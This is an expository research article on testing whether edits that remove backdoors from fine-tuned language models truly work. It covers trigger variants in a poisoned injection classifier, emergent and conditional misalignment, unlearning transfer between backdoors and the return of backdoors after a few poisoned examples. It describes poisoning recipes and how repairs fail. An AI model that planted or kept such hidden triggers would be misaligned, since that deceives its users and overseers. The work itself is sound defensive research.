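Most of the evidence on edits comes from new prompts of the same kind. Kim and colleagues measured NEEDLE on 200 triggered prompts per attack from test splits, and the agent experiments scored final edits on questions the agent had never seen. Sun and Troitskii's results for delta truncation don't provide even this evidence, because they chose how many components to keep using the same results they report.

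### What a clean score allows

Suppose an edited model still rhymes on a fraction p of triggered prompts. If the test prompts are independent draws, the chance that n of them show no rhyme is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean score, at 95% confidence, solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Prompts tested, none showing the behaviour | Highest compatible rate |
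|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

An editor needs about 30,000 prompts without a failure to claim a failure rate below one in 10,000. A single failure in 100 prompts raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3.0% to 4.7%. If an edit also spoils 1% of ordinary answers, a test of 100 ordinary prompts will miss the damage 37% of the time.

The formula assumes that responses to different prompts are independent. Twenty questions with ten triggers each give 200 prompts, but if the model's response depends mostly on the question, the test is closer to one with 20 prompts. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, report a drop in attack success from 70.3% to 0% on 1,000 samples. The p-value for this drop is about 10⁻²⁹⁹, but about 10⁻¹⁵ when they calculate it by instruction. The drop is highly significant either way, but a smaller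 one might not be significant when calculated by instruction.

The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt sampled. For example, a thousand clean answers to English questions that start with "marlinspike" give no limit for French questions that end with "marlinspikes".

### Variants of the trigger

A model may not learn the trigger exactly as its author wrote it. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B with rank-16 LoRA to label user prompts as "injection" (an attempt to smuggle instructions into an application) or "benign". The training data contained 546 clean examples and some poisoned ones, which were injections that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and were labelled "benign". RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards.

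Lelle then put 42 phrases in front of the 60 injections in the test set and counted how often the model called the injections benign. The table gives average rates for models trained with 20, 25 and 50 poisoned examples.

| Phrase before the injection | 20 examples | 25 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained trigger | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| The trigger with changed capitals, spacing or punctuation | 43% | 98% | 100% |
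| A different RFC and section | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| An RFC without a section | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Another authority with a section, such as ISO 27001 | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| A section number alone | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The model trained with 50 poisoned examples had mostly learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number. Standards from other bodies rarely triggered the behaviour, even when they had the same form, so the model had not learned a general category of technical citations. With fewer poisoned examples, the response was weaker and more specific to the exact trigger string.

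Results differed for other triggers and models. When Lelle used "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the trigger still worked with a changed verb or ending but not with changed capitals, and phrases from the other categories didn't trigger the behaviour. Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the RFC trigger, responded to the word "per". A phrase beginning with lower-case "per" triggered the behaviour 90% of the time, even when the rest was a meaningless string of rare words, compared with 5% for other phrases. Someone editing a model therefore can't tell from the trigger alone which part of it the model uses.

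An edit fitted to the exact trigger string may miss other strings that cause the same behaviour. Suppose a matrix in Lelle's classifier receives one feature for "RFC" and another for "8472 section 3.2". The trained trigger adds (1, 2) to the input, the delta's row for the "benign" direction is (6, 0), and the model gives the wrong label when the output exceeds 4. The trained trigger produces 6, and so does any other RFC citation, because the zero in the row removes the effect of the number.

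The editor compares prompts with and without the exact trigger and gets the direction t = (1, 2)/√5. Removing t from the read side of the delta changes the row to (4.8, −2.4). The trained trigger now gives 4.8 − 4.8 = 0, and the measured attack success rate falls to zero. A citation of a different RFC adds 1 to the "RFC" feature and nothing to the "8472 section 3.2" feature, so it gives 4.8 and still produces the injection.

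Averaging over several variants before computing t helps, because the numbers differ between citations while "RFC" stays the same. If each citation has its own number feature of size 2, an edit based on N citations leaves a new citation with an output of 24/(N + 4). That is 4.8 for one citation, 3 for four and 1 for twenty. However, the editor has to guess which kinds of variants to include. Twenty RFC citations that all begin with "per" wouldn't separate "per" from "RFC", so a test should also include each word of the trigger by itself.

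If the variants share an output direction, a write-side edit could cover all of them without a list. But "benign" is the correct label for most of the prompts that a classifier like Lelle's receives, so removing the direction for that label would stop the model from classifying those prompts correctly.

NEEDLE's results give little evidence about variants of the triggers. The trigger "BadMagic" can appear anywhere in the prompt, which gives some evidence about position, but the other trigger is a fixed line at the start, such as "Current year: 2024". Kim and colleagues measured attack success on prompts with these trained triggers, so the scores don't show whether "Current year: 2025" still produces an insult. The variations in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024), which studies attacks, could also be used to test repairs. The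 study moved the trigger within the prompt, used only part of it, replaced its words with synonyms, and tried it in a related task that the fine-tuning had not covered.

### Contexts that resemble the training data

A behaviour may also have a trigger that nobody recognised as one. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying so, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three common remedies. Each worked on the standard test questions, but the harmful answers came back when the prompt resembled the training data.

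To repair a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues trained it further on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. It then gave almost no harmful answers to eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When they added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, the rate of harmful answers rose about tenfold, to 0.41%, and most of these came from two of the eight questions. At that rate, a test of 100 answers would find no harmful ones about two times in three.

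Diluting the bad data with good data tied harmful answers much more closely to cues in the prompt. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 22.3% of questions that asked for a Python string, and to less than 0.4% without that instruction. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the prompt said "fishing trip" instead.

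These remedies show which prompts to add to the test, but not how often a low-rank edit fails in the same way, because none of them edits the weights directly. For the gardening model, the test should include prompts in the style of its training questions, prompts about sailing and rope work, and prompts that share a format with the triggered examples. If the triggered examples were all numbered lists, the list format may have become part of the marker.

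Kim and colleagues score up to 256 tokens of each answer, or 512 for code, and some studies score far fewer. A model that starts in plain prose and begins to rhyme after the scored portion would pass such tests. Evidence on edited weights is also lacking for long conversations in which the marker appears many turns before the answer.

### Unlearning one trigger can weaken others

Someone who downloads a model may know one of its triggers and suspect that there are more. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to the other backdoors when a defender removes one. The study used six models of roughly one to eight billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Each model was meant to have eight backdoors, one for each of these effects: switching the text to French or to German, making it positive or negative, putting it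 in upper or lower case, and producing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French.

To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text. In 1% of the samples they inserted that backdoor's trigger and kept the original text after it, so the model learned to continue the text as if the trigger were absent. They trained a control model the same way but without triggers. They then tested every backdoor on 1,000 new passages.

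In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed capitals also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor left it almost intact. The control training didn't weaken any of the backdoors, so forgetting doesn't explain the suppression. In Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted the French and German triggers during the original training, removing either backdoor also removed the other. In every model, removing other backdoors hardly affected the two fixed sentences.

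Bouger and colleagues explain the transfer by comparing how each removal changes the model's internal activations. For every attention head and MLP, they measure how far the activation on a triggered prompt moves during a removal, which gives a profile of changes across the model. The distance between the profiles of removals i and j is

CASD = Σ |dᵢ − dⱼ|

where the sum runs over all heads and MLPs, and d is the average movement at each one. A backdoor tended to disappear when the removal of a different one produced nearly the same profile as its own removal would have. The rank correlation between this distance and the remaining attack success rate was 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.72 in Gaperon-8B. The measure records how far each activation moves but not in which direction, so two removals can have the same profile and still do different things.

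Whether this transfer is repair or broad suppression depends on what the model has learned. It may now ignore any run of three odd words, which would be close to a repair for this family of triggers. Bouger and colleagues mention the triggers' shared form as a limit of their study. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the triggers for fixed sentences had the same form and mostly survived. The model may also have become less likely to depart from the language, tone and capitals of the preceding text. This would explain why removing a case trigger weakens a language trigger while the fixed-sentence triggers mostly survive. But it would be a form of suppression, and might also affect a user who wants the next paragraph in French.

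The published tests don't settle whether the models can still change language or write in capitals when asked. The models' scores on three English multiple-choice benchmarks stayed within about a point of the control's, but those benchmarks don't test either ability. The four-cell test would settle the question if each model had to translate a passage into French both with and without the old triggers.

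Bouger and colleagues also ran a small test with a different kind of trigger, replacing the three words that triggered positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji trigger, but removing the emoji trigger noticeably weakened the French one. They tested only this pair, which they think was a poor choice for detecting transfer.

One suggested defence is for a developer to plant harmless backdoors in a model and then remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's unknown ones as well. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tried this kind of defence on agents, which are language models that act through tools. Training in the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and unlearning it afterwards removed almost all the rest. In models with several backdoors, decontaminating one known backdoor removed 52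 of the 60 others.

If those 60 cases are typical, the true share lies between about 76% and 93%. A defender who doesn't know the remaining trigger can't tell whether it survived the repair. The same breadth is also a drawback if the model has a trigger that somebody wants to keep, such as a code word that makes the gardening model answer in metric units. A repair aimed at "marlinspike" should leave that code word working, so tests should include every trigger the developer meant to keep.

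### Other seeds and other models

The random seed sets the starting values of the matrices being trained and the order of the examples. Lelle trained three versions of the RFC classifier at each of several poison counts, changing the seed and the choice of poisoned examples together. With 22 poisoned examples, the average attack success rate was 69%, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Three backdoored Llama models trained with the same recipe and 25 examples had rates of about 97%, 90% and 30%. The third model's rate would be low even after an edit that did very little, so an editor should report the rate before and after the edit for every seed.

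Copies of a model trained with different seeds can also respond differently to the same remedy. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that made the model claim to be Hitler, using a training instruction meant to keep that persona from spreading. Without any instruction at test time, most copies hardly ever made the claim, while models trained without the remedy made it in 31% of answers. They excluded one copy on which the remedy had failed. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the remaining copies still never made the claim and others made it 90% of the time. A researcher with only one of these copies could have reported either a complete success or a near-total failure.

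A harder test takes a direction from one fine-tuned model and removes it from another. Researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-14B on several sets of bad advice, which made them broadly misaligned. In a copy trained on bad medical advice with nine rank-one LoRA adapters, they computed the difference between average internal states on harmful and harmless answers. Removing that direction from the residual stream cut the same model's share of harmful answers from 11.25% to 1%. Removing it from a second model, trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports with 336 adapters of rank 32, cut the share from 20.2% to 4.5%. Because the direction worked in both models despite their different training data and very different numbers of adapter weights, they probably share part of the mechanism.

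When the researchers trained a single rank-one adapter to produce the same misalignment, its write direction was nearly orthogonal to the direction computed from internal states at that layer, with a cosine similarity of 0.04. Removing the computed direction from the adapter's write vector reduced misalignment by 30%, while removing it from the residual stream at that layer reduced misalignment by 76%. The changes that the two directions caused further downstream had a similarity of 0.42. The researchers suggest that both directions contain a shared part along with a lot of noise, and that later layers turn them into similar effects.

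A low similarity between a singular component and a behaviour direction is therefore weak evidence that the component is harmless. A direction can also transfer between models whose write vectors look different. But the harmful answers appeared without a trigger, and the test removed the direction from the model's internal state on every prompt. The result shows that suppression can carry over between fine-tunes of the same original model. It is still unclear whether a read-side repair of a marker can carry over too, since two fine-tunes may attach the same behaviour to quite different words.

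Moving a repair to another model family is harder still. The internal directions of different models don't correspond, so an editor can reuse only the procedure. Fu and Gao removed one direction from each LoRA matrix and got an attack success rate of zero in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Removing one was not enough on Spark-X2.6-4B, where the backdoor was spread over several components of similar size. Lelle's detector, which examines a model's weights, also did worse on a larger model. It scored a perfect 1.00 at separating poisoned from clean adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but 0.65 on the 7-billion-parameter version, where 0.5 is chance.

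### Training after the edit

People who download a model often train it further, and this can change any weight the editor changed. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense (2024)* found that backdoors return in purified models when an attacker retunes them, and left language models to future work. Kim and colleagues also list persistence under later training as something still to test for NEEDLE.

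Fu and Gao tested whether further training can restore LoRA backdoors that insert malicious commands or links. They first applied several defences that reduce attack success to zero, including NEEDLE, and then trained each edited model on five poisoned examples. After one pass through the examples, attack success was between 91.7% and 100% for most of the defences. After a second pass, it was 100% for all the existing defences.

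The control, a model that had never had the backdoor, also reached 100% after two passes, so that figure shows only how easily five examples can poison a small model. After one pass, however, the control was still at 0%. The edited models relearned the backdoor much faster, which means the edits had left part of it in place.

Fu and Gao's explanation follows from the two halves of a LoRA matrix. The update is βBA, where A reads the input z, B writes the output, and β is a fixed scale. Projecting the behaviour's direction u out of B gives

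B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B

so the matrix no longer writes along u. But A is unchanged and still passes on the signal from the trigger. If g is the error signal at the matrix's output during later training, the gradient for B′ along u is the average over the training examples of

β(uᵀg)(Az)ᵀ

This is nonzero as long as Az responds to the trigger and the poisoned examples call for more output along u. In the gardening model, the layer would still respond to "marlinspike" and would have lost only the output that makes the model rhyme, which a few examples can restore. Editing both A and B slowed the behaviour's return, to 48.7% after one pass, but it still reached 100% after two.

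Fu and Gao's method removes six directions from both sides of each rank-8 update and replaces them with directions from a harmless adapter. The backdoor rate was then about 1% after one pass and 43% after two, measured on 50 prompts with each of three seeds. Their algebra implies that removing six of the eight directions mostly restores the original model, since removing all eight restores it exactly. Part of the resistance may therefore come from reverting to the original model, which would also discard useful training.

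*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* reports a more hopeful result on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Models defended by pruning returned to high attack success rates after training on as few as 50 poisoned examples. The rate rose much more slowly in models defended by removing the altered directions. The comparison doesn't include a model that never had the backdoor, so it can't show how close the edit came to erasing the backdoor.

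Most users won't attack a model with five poisoned examples. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary further training instead in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*. They projected the refusal direction out of five language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, fully for the Llama models and partly for the others, which lowered the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. They then continued training on a general instruction dataset in which about one example in a thousand was a refusal, and the refusal rate rose to 61%.

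They express the surviving share of the edit's effect as

P = (R_original − R_retrained) / (R_original − R_edited)

where R is the refusal rate. For Llama-3.2-3B this is (0.97 − 0.63)/(0.97 − 0.08), or 0.38, and the average over the five models was 0.31. Under a second kind of training, which rewards answers that a scoring model rates highly, the average was 0.98. The two runs used different data, so the difference doesn't show that one kind of training is safer than the other.

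Further training barely changed the edit itself. Glass and colleagues found that the matrices had recovered an average of 0.4%, and never more than 0.79%, of their original output along the refusal direction. The models had learned to refuse again by another mechanism. An intact projection after further training is therefore very weak evidence of how a model behaves.

Later training would be less likely to restore a planted trigger than refusal. Refusal is part of the models' original training and appears in many datasets, whereas ordinary text rarely pairs "marlinspike" with rhymes. The link is most likely to return when a company repairs its model and then continues training on the old file, which still contains the rhyming examples.

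Neither experiment tests whether the repair survives ordinary further training, which is what most users would do next. Testing this takes three models, all given the same further training on data without the trigger: the edited model, the backdoored model before the edit, and one that never had the backdoor. If the rhyming then appears in the edited and unedited models but not in the third, the repair has failed. If it is absent from both the edited and unedited models, the later training was enough to remove it, so its absence from the edited model can't be credited to the edit.
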